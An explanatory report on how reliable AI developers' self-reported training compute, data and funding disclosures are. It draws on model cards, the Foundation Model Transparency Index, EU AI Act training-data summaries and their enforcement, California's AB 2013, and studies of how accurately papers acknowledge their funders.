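# Reliability of AI developers' self-reported training compute, data and funding

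## What do developers report about a model, and what would make a report reliable?

AI developers publish information about how much computation they used to train their models, what data they used and, mostly in academic work, who funded the work. Regulators use the reported figures to classify models, and researchers and governments rely on the reports in arguments about trade, cost and copyright. Nearly all of these reports are self-reports, written by the people who made the model. A self-report may well be true, but the reader is relying on the word of an interested party.

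### Where the statements appear

Statements about money usually sit in a paper's acknowledgements, where authors name whoever funded or otherwise helped the work. Many funders require an acknowledgement, but there is no standard format. Bibliometric researchers read acknowledgements in bulk, because the Web of Science, a large index of journal papers, has collected the funders named in them since 2008. Paul-Hus and Desrochers (2019), in *Acknowledgements are not just thank you notes*, sorted 3,754 acknowledgement sentences by hand. About 22% disclosed funding, 18% were disclaimers (typically that the funder had no role in the study), and 9% concerned materials and resources, including thanks for supercomputer time. Donated computing time can be the largest contribution an AI project receives, and it may appear only as a thank-you with no sum attached.

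Compute and data figures appear mainly in model cards and in technical reports, long papers that developers write and often post online themselves. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card as a record of one or two pages to accompany a released model, for readers ranging from engineers and policymakers to people affected by a model's decisions. They asked for little about training. They included no heading for compute or funding, warned that information on training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and told companies that they need not reveal proprietary techniques. Cards also tend to link to longer documents that contain more, so an audit of the cards alone will undercount what developers disclose. In *ES-Trace* (2026), an audit of code-writing models, none of 26 model cards included the field for carbon emissions,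 while the technical papers disclosed more about environmental impact.

The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, following a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". Providers also fill in a second document, the *Model Documentation Form*, which is part of the EU's voluntary code of practice and which most of the public never sees. The EU's AI Office can request the training compute to two significant figures. National authorities can get only the order of magnitude, and companies that build products on the model get no compute figure. The provider may give a "measured or estimated" amount. The form records data provenance with tick-boxes for options such as web crawling and user data,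 and it has no field for funding.

Officials now read these forms. On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). The Commission can also evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

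### The terms in a typical report

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, contains enough figures to introduce the vocabulary of such reports.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a chunk of text that is often a word or part of a word. DeepSeek reported training the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Nearly all of that training happened in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In post-training, the shorter stage that follows, developers use selected examples and feedback to make the model follow instructions or reason better.

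Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and developers commonly estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chip: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. It calculated the widely quoted cost of $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, so the figure is an estimate rather than a billed amount.

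Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires knowing utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes to useful work. Utilisation never reaches 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If a chip could perform 1,000 trillion operations a second and performs 400 trillion useful ones, its utilisation is 40%.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It complicates every count above, because training the teacher also took compute, data and money.

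### How a report can fail

The plainest failure in a report is an omission. DeepSeek used a second model, DeepSeek-R1, as a teacher for V3, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that DeepSeek left R1's development costs out of the paper that introduced R1. An omission is little evidence of what actually happened. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documents behind 41 model entries and found that later releases often disclosed less than earlier ones. A zero in its scoring means insufficient disclosure, and the paper draws no conclusion about the underlying practice.

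Vagueness is more common than it looks, because readers can miss a lack of detail when a report does address the topic. Meta's report on its first Llama model named the data sources and the share of each. Islam and Zaman note that its later Llama reports gave broader descriptions or proportions by category. A figure can also be vague if it is in the wrong unit. DeepSeek gave the size of R1's distillation data as about 800,000 samples, with no token count. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), a comparison of training costs, therefore had to assume an average of 750 tokens per sample, or 600 million tokens in all. If the true average was 1,500, which would also be consistent with what DeepSeek reported, the paper's compute estimate for that step is half what it should be.

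Honest errors are often mistakes of unit or memory. For example, *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a project on checking AI-written research reports, includes a statement that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" GPU-hours, a thousand times the true figure of 2.788M. The automated checker caught this error but wrongly described the $5.6 million cost as a community estimate absent from DeepSeek's paper. DeepSeek made neither mistake, but a developer's own staff copy figures between documents in a similar way. On funding, Paul-Hus and Desrochers quote earlier studies warning that researchers misspell funders' names or forget which grant paid for what.

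A misstatement is deliberate when the writer knows it is false. Suppose a laboratory trains on pirated books and states that all its text came from licensed sources. Someone who misunderstood the data pipeline could write the same sentence by mistake. Distinguishing the two requires evidence of what the writer knew, such as internal messages, which outsiders rarely see unless a court orders their release. A report can also give a false impression even when each number is accurate. Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million as an example, calling it misleadingly low because it left out the teacher model. The figure alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek intended to mislead.

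Misattribution means crediting a source that did not support the work or failing to credit one that did. Vagueness, honest error and deliberate misstatement can each cause it. If a team funded by both a company and a national science agency thanks "our partners", readers may credit the agency alone. If a junior author pastes in last year's acknowledgement, the paper credits an expired grant. And if the team expects the company's name to invite suspicion, they may leave it out on purpose. A paper with no acknowledgement is a different case because it makes no attribution that could be wrong. But when a paper lists some funders, readers tend to assume the list is complete, so a missing name misleads them.

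### Why a developer might shade the figures

The most obvious motive is reputation, because a strong model trained on little compute makes its developers look clever. Investors may also reward that efficiency, or they may prefer evidence of enormous scale. Copyright liability discourages developers from describing their data in detail, because naming a dataset gives a potential plaintiff a starting point for a lawsuit.

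A Chinese developer that had trained on chips it could not lawfully buy under export controls would have an obvious reason to misreport their type or number. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed on better chips, and treats the gap as evidence that American chip controls cannot fully stop China from building near-frontier models. It also mentions that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers.

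Regulatory thresholds also give a developer whose model is just over the line a reason to count compute narrowly. Under the EU rules, transparency duties begin at 10^23 FLOP of training compute and a model counts as a systemic risk above 10^25, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia entry. Casper and colleagues expect "creative compliance" of this kind wherever the counting rules are loose. Because developers have motives to report high figures as well as low ones, readers cannot simply assume that reported figures are too low and adjust them upwards.

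### Three kinds of check

The easiest check is whether a developer's figures agree with one another, and DeepSeek's do. It reported 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 2.664 million GPU-hours, exactly its pretraining figure. Spread over the 2,048 chips it described, that is about 54 days, which fits its statement that pretraining took less than two months. An outside formula in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours for the model, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

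Agreement between a developer's reported compute, parameters and training tokens is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer may have calculated one figure from the others. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), for example, states that its compute figures come from a theoretical formula "rather than measured GPU wall-clock time", so they necessarily match the parameters and tokens used in the formula. A developer could use the same formula to produce consistent figures for a training run that never happened. Disagreement is more informative, because it means that at least one figure is wrong or that the figures describe different things.

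A stronger test is to compare the self-report with a record that someone outside the company made for another purpose, such as a cloud provider's invoice, a funder's grant register or a court exhibit. The cloud provider wants to be paid the right amount and has no stake in how efficient the model looks. The EU's documentation form is not independent evidence, because the developer fills it in. The threat of a fine makes lying on the form riskier but doesn't independently confirm what the developer reports.

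Reports can also be scored against records, usually by precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported items that are true. Recall is the share of true items that the authors reported. Suppose a company's payment records show that it funded five out of ten papers. Authors name the company as a funder in four papers, and the records confirm three of those. Precision is three out of four, or 75%. Recall is three out of five, or 60%, because authors did not name the company in two of the papers it funded.

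| | Company paid | Company did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Authors name the company | 3 | 1 |
| Authors do not name it | 2 | 4 |

Precision ignores omissions, so a report containing only one true fact has perfect precision. Recall accounts for omissions but is harder to measure, because it requires a complete list of what was true, and for most models no outsider has one.

Researchers can check some claims about a model by measuring the model itself. The first version of *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026), a paper on training a small language model across two desktop machines, gave no parameter count, only a setting called depth, which was 20. For the second version, the researchers counted the numbers stored in the saved model files and got 896,533,746 parameters, which matched the training software's own report. Anyone with the files could repeat the count. This method works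 well for parameters but badly for most other claims, because a saved model contains no log of the chips or hours used to train it. Even an exact parameter count can need interpreting. Nearly half of that model's parameters are in lookup tables, which add little arithmetic per token.

### An invented model card

The card below is invented, but its wording is of a familiar kind.

| Entry | Developer's statement |
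|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.5 million GPU-hours on H100-class chips |
| Training data | "publicly available web data" |
| Funding | "supported by a public research grant" |

The parameter count is the only one of these entries that a reader today could confirm outright, and only if the developer released the model files. A reader can't count the parameters of a model available only through an online service.

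Readers can use arithmetic to check whether the parameters, tokens and GPU-hours could plausibly belong to the same training run, but not whether the run took place as described or whether the hours include failed attempts and post-training. "H100-class" is also imprecise, since it could cover several chips with different peak speeds.

A reader can test almost nothing in the data entry. "Publicly available" describes how the developer could access the pages, not which pages it took or whether their owners had agreed. If the model is on the EU market, its public summary might give more detail.

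The card doesn't include the funder's name or a grant number, so a reader wouldn't know which register to search for the grant. "Supported by" also doesn't specify how much the grant paid for. This training run would have cost $3 million at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, and the grant might have covered all of that or only one researcher's salary.

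## How much do developers disclose, voluntarily and under the law?

Most large companies publish little about their training data and compute, which leaves outsiders few figures to check. Most of the evidence on disclosure comes from researchers who score companies' documents against a fixed list of questions. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to penalise companies that leave out information that its law requires them to disclose.

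### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that can serve many purposes, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earns one point per indicator by disclosing a particular fact about its main model or its practices.

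Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens after release. Of the upstream indicators, 20 are about data and nine are about compute: the amount used in the final training run, the amount including experiments, the duration, the hardware, the provider, the energy, carbon and water used, and how the company divides compute between its teams. Another upstream indicator covers what the model cost to build, but none covers who funded it.

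The team contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write their own reports, answering each indicator in turn. They had four weeks, or up to six if they asked. The team wrote reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out, using public documents and an AI agent that searched the same kinds of sources. The other ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined or did not reply, and one said its staff were too busy.

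Two team members then scored each report independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could respond to their draft scores, and on average they clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 indicators. This stage raised the average score by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into corresponding with the team.

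The final average score was 40.69 out of 100 (the paper's abstract gives 40). The table shows each company's total and the share of points it earned in three upstream areas.

| Company | Total score | Data acquisition | Data properties | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 0% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
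| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| Amazon | 39 | 17% | 0% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 20% | 11% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 11% |

Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each earned a single compute point, for disclosing who provided their computing. Amazon and Google run their own clouds, so their points overstate how much they revealed. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to other businesses, disclosed how much compute they used. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclose least about the models that Epoch AI, a research group, estimates used the most compute.

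The upstream scores are probably low because the companies disclosed little, not because the search missed what they disclosed. For the six companies whose reports the team wrote, the AI agent often found information the researchers had missed, but it was mostly about how people use the models. The agent found extra information on data and compute for at most one indicator per company.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies withhold information partly because of copyright lawsuits, and that they may also regard their computing capacity as a competitive advantage. Those pressures can't be the whole explanation, because IBM earned all 34 upstream points while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The type of customer may also matter, since the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many upstream points as the others, according to the index's own website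 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

### Why the average fell

The average score fell 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, mostly because the team scored a different set of companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025, and all four scored poorly. Five companies from the 2024 edition were absent, including that year's top scorer. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of 6 points.

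Even that smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the team also rewrote the indicators. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same. Fifty-five were new, and the team made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Many became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in very broad terms, such as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. A few indicators became easier. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources of each type, and if a company lacks a figure because its cloud provider holds it, the company can earn the point by saying so and naming the provider.

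Nobody can say how much of the 6-point fall came from the stricter rules without rescoring the 2024 disclosures on the 2025 questions. Some of it was certainly a real loss of information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but none of these in 2025. IBM and Writer both improved substantially under the new questions, so the stricter rules did not make lower scores inevitable.

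Stanford CRFM reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that write their own reports can include previously unpublished facts, and in 2024 they did so on an average of 16.6 indicators. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell 37 points and Anthropic's only 5, so a company that stops taking part can still keep most of its score if its public documents are good enough.

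### What a high score means

The scorers judge whether a statement answers the question, but their procedure doesn't include checking whether it is true. If two companies each reported 5 × 10^24 FLOP and described how they had estimated it, both would earn the point, even if one had made the number up. The high rate of agreement between scorers isn't evidence that the statements are true, because the scorers were agreeing about whether an answer was adequate.

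Some points depend on things that outsiders can inspect, such as the model files a company must release to earn the point for open weights. For compute, energy use and licensed data, the company only has to make a statement. The index is therefore closer to a measure of recall (how much of the relevant information a company discloses) than of precision (how much of what it discloses is true). It measures recall only if the answers are true, and it uses its list of questions in place of a complete list of facts. IBM's score of 95 means that it gave adequate answers to 95 questions, so an auditor would have far more statements to test from IBM than from Midjourney.

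### What happens from one release to the next

The index is a poor guide to trends because its questions changed. Islam and Zaman avoided this problem in their October 2026 audit by applying the same 24 of its indicators to all 41 entries. The entries come from 17 model families, and each is one release or a group of variants that a developer documented together. The audit covers only pretraining. All the models have downloadable weights, and for 14 entries the developer also released substantial training code and either the data or detailed information about it.

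ChatGPT did the first round of coding, extracting evidence from the technical reports and associated official documents and proposing a score of 1 or 0 for each indicator. One of the two researchers then checked every decision against the sources, and the other checked them again. The second researcher could see the existing records, so the audit does not independently measure how often two readers would agree.

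The average entry met 8.9 of the 24 criteria. The 14 entries in the more open group scored between 14 and 18, and the other 27 between 1 and 10. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since releasing training code both puts a model in the more open group and earns it a point. But the low scores of the other 27 show that a developer can release a model's weights while revealing little about how it made the model.

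Islam and Zaman then compared each release with its predecessor in the same family, which gave 24 comparisons in ten families. Scores fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Later releases lost credit on 38 indicators and gained it on 28.

Two comparisons account for the entire net loss of ten indicators. Meta's Llama 2 lost seven indicators and gained three relative to the first Llama. Falcon 2, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, lost six relative to the original Falcon models and gained none. The other 22 comparisons together show 25 gains and 25 losses. The audit is therefore better evidence of inconsistency than of a general decline. Some model families did decline steadily, however. DeepSeek's entries scored 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3, ending with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

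Inconsistency is a problem in itself for anyone who relies on these documents, because the total score can stay the same even when a report drops the one fact they need. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, unusually open models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, both scored 17. OLMo 3 gained credit for describing its web crawler, the subject areas in its data and its hardware, but lost credit for its training compute, its compute provider and the models it was derived from. The newer report would therefore be less useful to someone comparing the compute behind the two models.

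Llama 3.1 scored 8, up from Llama 2's 6, because Meta described its data processing and hardware in more detail. It lost credit on two other data questions, and its report did not restore the list of named sources from the first Llama report. That list had seven entries, including 67% from Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), 4.5% from GitHub and 4.5% from books. The Llama 3.1 report instead divided the data into general knowledge (50%), mathematics and reasoning (25%), code (17%) and multilingual text (8%), which does not show authors whether books were used.

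Compute was among the weakest areas. Only two of the 41 entries met the criterion for compute used in the final training run. The criterion requires both a figure and an explanation of how the developer measured or estimated it. Meta stated a pretraining budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 but got no credit because it did not explain the figure to the required standard. DeepSeek-V3 also failed the criterion, despite its detailed GPU-hour figures. Two in 41 therefore understates how many developers published something about compute, but it is a fairer count of how many published enough for a reader to see where the number came from.

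Developers also disclosed the size of their training data more often than its contents. Thirty-seven entries gave the size of the training data, but only three gave an adequate breakdown by subject area and two by language. No entry named an outside party with direct access to the data.

The audit has several limits:

- It includes no closed models such as GPT or Claude, and it favours models with technical reports, which are probably better documented than most.
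- A group of variants got credit if any one of them met a criterion, which raises some scores.
- The researchers scored the documents as they stood in 2026, so older models had had longer to accumulate them.
- A later release got credit for an earlier description only if its developer stated that the description still applied. Some of the 38 losses may therefore be cases in which nothing had changed and the developer did not bother to repeat itself.

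### Checklists for conference papers

Several AI conferences ask authors to complete a reproducibility checklist when they submit a paper, including questions about the compute they used. These answers are also self-reported. One test would be to sample papers whose checklists have a "yes" for compute and see whether they contain the figures.

In the main study of the checklists, *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), Magnusson, Smith and Dodge analysed 10,405 anonymous checklist responses from conferences on language processing. They found signs that reporting had improved after the conferences introduced the checklist. They also found that submissions with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. This may simply mean that careful authors write better papers, but it also gives authors a reason to tick "yes" when in doubt. Because the study looked only at the checklist answers, it can't show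 how often authors ticked "yes" about compute and then left the figures out.

### What the EU requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act made part of this voluntary disclosure mandatory. It requires providers to produce the public summary and the documentation for regulators, and to adopt a copyright policy, according to the European Commission's guidance.

Providers send the documentation through a secure platform, EU SEND, and the EU has its own rules for estimating the compute figures in it. The public never sees those figures, so the law does little to fill the gap in compute reporting that the index and the release audit both found.

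According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the public summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. The Act requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed", and the Commission's template defines what that means. For data crawled from the web, for example, the template requires providers to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies. A fully compliant summary would therefore name the largest crawled websites but leave out most of the others.

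The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, so for the first year a provider could ignore the requirement without risking a fine.

### How good the published summaries are

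The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looks for the summaries and grades them using a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz set out in a peer-reviewed paper in 2026. Each summary gets two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency and one for usefulness. Roughly, the transparency grade reflects whether the summary contains the information, and the usefulness grade reflects whether a copyright holder or other affected person could act on it.

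Five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and believed that 20 models lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December 2026, its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 missing ones. Both numbers had roughly doubled, so the share of listed models with a summary remained about two thirds. This share is only a rough measure of compliance, because the 80 summaries include several for older models whose providers could have waited until 2027.

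The clearest change was among Chinese developers. In August the group found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. By December it had also graded summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

The tracker had grades for 64 of the 80 summaries. Ignoring pluses, they break down as follows.

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 4 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
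| D or F | 3 | 27 |

The best grades went mostly to small or publicly minded developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness. A lack of staff or money can't explain the low grades, since the companies with the most resources did worse than a startup.

The AI Accountability Lab reported in its August assessment that the summaries were hard to find, and that OpenAI's was on a general help page instead of with its other model documents. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl but not which version. Common Crawl periodically releases a new, dated collection, so nobody can work out which pages a developer took without knowing the version. None of the providers named the websites it had crawled, although the template includes a request for them. Some, such as Mistral, also did not identify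 their crawlers, so website owners cannot block them by name.

Vague wording was common too. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, so it is unclear whether it did so for the model in question. Google issued single summaries for whole families of models, even when it had trained the models in significantly different ways. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries, which often revealed important differences within a family.

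The group also found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources disputed in current lawsuits over AI training. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's summary contained no information about which domains it had scraped. This omission does not prove that Anthropic used the comments, because the allegation may be wrong.

These assessments warrant caution. The AI Accountability Lab is openly critical of the companies and accuses most of them of trying to "box-tick" their way out of the law. Its grades are its own judgements, and the AI Office may disagree about how much detail is sufficient. The lab's list of missing summaries is preliminary, and some entries depend on whether a modified version of a model legally needs its own summary. OpenAI, for example, published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and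 might not need a second one if Sol is a modified version of Luna. The lab treats such models as separate, which lengthens its list. Google has the most entries, perhaps partly because it often covers several models in one document.

A good record of voluntary disclosure does not seem to carry over to disclosure required by law. IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in the transparency index, yet the AI Accountability Lab could not find summaries for four of IBM's Granite models or two of Writer's models. One of these was Palmyra X5, the model on which the index scored Writer. Microsoft's Phi-4 also had mixed results. It met seven of the 24 criteria in the audit by Islam and Zaman, above the average for models with open weights only, but its public summary got a D for transparency and the only F for usefulness. A developer's technical staff may write one document and its lawyers the other,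 and reading only one could give the wrong impression of how much the developer has disclosed.

### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office first contacted providers informally, holding what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" before August 2026. The Commission described these dialogues as its preferred first tool even after its powers took effect.

In late August, the Commission sent formal requests for information, partly about the missing summaries. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not replied to informal questions about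 copyright. Companies must answer, and if one does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September but did not name the recipients. The requests are a preliminary step and may not lead to a formal investigation, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, says the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. Whistleblowers could matter a great deal for accuracy, because an employee who worked on the data may know that a summary is false when no outsider could tell.

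The reported copyright requests focus on providers that published nothing or did not reply. A provider that publishes a vague summary on time is safer, at least for now. If the AI Office accepts such summaries, other providers will have little reason to write better ones. The requests may have prompted some of the summaries published during the autumn, but new model releases would also have led to some, and the tracker's counts don't distinguish between the two.

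### California's training-data law

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of generative AI systems that people in California can use, including systems released as far back as 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover 12 items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data, when the developer collected the data, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law does not require developers to disclose compute or funding.

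Some of these questions are more direct than the EU's. A developer must state whether its datasets contain anything protected by copyright, and a false answer could be damaging in a copyright lawsuit. But the law does not define how detailed a high-level summary must be, and it sets no specific penalty for a poor one. OpenAI and Anthropic posted pages that describe their data in broad categories without listing individual datasets. A similar level of detail earned their EU summaries low grades for usefulness.

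xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. The company argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI has since published EU summaries for two of its Grok models, and the AI Accountability Lab gave both of them a C for usefulness.

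## How accurately do scientific papers say who paid for them?

Funding is easier to check than compute or training data, because public funders keep lists of their grants and often of the resulting papers. Researchers have compared such lists with the funding details of more than 200,000 papers. Most of those papers are unrelated to AI, but the comparisons show how accurately authors report a fact they usually have little reason to hide.

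### A survey of astronomers

Stahlman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Funding Acknowledgements as Research Data*, surveyed astronomers whose papers listed a US National Science Foundation (NSF) grant in their acknowledgements. Only 71.4% of them said NSF had funded the research.

A companion paper, Stahlman's *Evaluating the (in)accessibility of data behind papers in astronomy* (2022), describes the survey's method. Stahlman searched Web of Science for NSF award numbers and found 477 astronomy papers published between 2016 and 2019. The corresponding author of each paper received a questionnaire in May 2019, and 107 completed it within the two weeks allowed. Most of the questions were about data sharing, but one near the end was "Which agency or agencies funded the research presented in this paper?" Authors could select multiple answers, including NSF, NASA, their own institution, private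 foundations and foreign agencies.

A few of the 107 people probably skipped the question, because no whole number out of 107 makes 71.4% (75 out of 105 would fit). In a group of that size, chance alone could move the result to between about 63% and 80%. The authors who replied may also differ from the 78% who did not.

Stahlman attributes this to funding streams that can be fluid and are not always apparent to authors. A university might pay the lead author's salary while an NSF grant pays for a co-author's student and NASA pays for the telescope time. Two years later, the lead author may remember only the NASA funding.

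The survey compares one self-report with another, so it can't show that 29% of the acknowledgements were false. If the survey answers were right, the acknowledgements had a precision of 71.4%. If the acknowledgements were right, the survey answers had a recall of 71.4% because authors had forgotten some of their funding. Both could also be right, since an author may acknowledge a grant that paid for one conference trip without counting it as having "funded the research presented". Web of Science may also have attached some grant numbers to the wrong papers, in which case the authors made no mistake.

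Only a third record could settle the matter, such as grant accounts showing whose salary the money paid and when. Astronomy's main literature index has recently added NSF and NASA awards, according to *Transitioning from ADS to SciX to Serve 21st Century Astronomy* (2026), but it identifies them from the text of papers, typically the acknowledgements. It can therefore help a reader confirm that a grant exists, but not that the grant paid for the paper.

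Stahlman's survey also could not detect NSF-funded papers that failed to credit NSF, because every paper in this group credited it.

### Starting from the grant

To find omissions, researchers start with a funder's list of papers and look for the funder's name in each one. The largest check of this kind, *Funding Reporting Compliance in Metadata of Published Articles* by Mijatović, Pina and colleagues, covered 209,635 articles linked to grants from NSF, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and two European Union schemes between 2014 and 2020. In Scopus, another large index of papers, 57.3% of these articles' funding statements contained both the funding agency and the correct grant number.

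Some of the other 90,000 or so articles did name their funder, and may have failed because of a mistyped grant number. Papers funded by the European Research Council also had to mention Horizon 2020, the EU programme that the money came from, so a paper with the right council and grant number could still fail. The council's papers had the lowest accuracy, perhaps partly because of this extra condition, and NSF's had the highest.

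Mijatović and colleagues also found that the odds of a correct statement fell by about 6% with each additional author and rose by 57% with each later year of publication. Papers with more funders did slightly better, perhaps because people who manage several grants are used to the paperwork.

Kramer and de Jonge (2022), in *The availability and completeness of open funder metadata*, ran a similar check on 5,004 papers that researchers had reported as results of funding from the Dutch Research Council (NWO). They looked for NWO in Crossref, a registry where publishers deposit basic details of their papers. According to a follow-up, *Funding metadata in OpenAlex*, Crossref had some funding information for 67% of the papers, NWO's name for 53% and the correct identification code for NWO for 45%.

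Researchers have run smaller checks since the 1990s. *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues, 2016) lists three of them, which the table below shows alongside the newer results.

| Funder | Papers | What counted as a pass | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's medical research council (Butler, 2001) | 2,962 | Paper acknowledges the council | 75% |
| An EU biotechnology programme (Lewison, 1994) | 584 | Paper acknowledges funding | 73% |
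| Dutch climate programmes (Koier and Horlings, 2014) | 221 | Paper acknowledges funding | 53% |
| NSF, NIH and two EU schemes (Mijatović and colleagues) | 209,635 | Correct agency and grant number in Scopus | 57% |
| Dutch Research Council (Kramer and de Jonge) | 5,004 | Correct funder name in Crossref | 53% |
| Dutch Research Council (Kramer and de Jonge) | 5,004 | Correct funder code in Crossref | 45% |

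The results vary partly because the tests differ. An author who writes "supported by the Dutch Research Council" has been honest and reasonably complete, but the paper fails the last test if the publisher does not add the code. These figures are therefore poor estimates of how often authors leave out a funder, and the last three probably overstate it.

The funders' lists can also be wrong. NWO's list came from researchers reporting on their own grants, who have a reason to make their grants look productive. If a researcher lists a paper that the grant barely supported and doesn't mention the grant in the paper, the mismatch counts as an omission, although the paper may be more accurate than the list.

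### Authors' mistakes and databases' mistakes

Mijatović and colleagues and Kramer and de Jonge looked at databases, so their results mix what authors left out with what publishers and databases lost. Grassano and colleagues separated the two by reading the funding information in 7,510 cancer papers from 2011, each with at least one author in the UK, and recording the funders by hand. They found at least one funder in 3,914 papers (52.1%). They then compared their list with Web of Science and with MEDLINE/PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database.

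| | Web of Science | MEDLINE/PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: papers with a funder that the database marked as funded | 92.8% | 41.9% |
| Precision: papers marked as funded that did name a funder | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| Correctly marked papers with an incorrect list of funders | 32.0% | 75.2% |

MEDLINE's errors were nearly all omissions, because it covered mainly large American funders and a few big foreign ones. It listed 17 distinct funders for these papers, while the researchers had found 2,549. In Web of Science, 21.5% of the funder lists were too long and 10.5% were too short. Its true error rate may be higher than the combined 32%, because the researchers compared the number of funders on each list and would have missed a wrong name in place of a right one.

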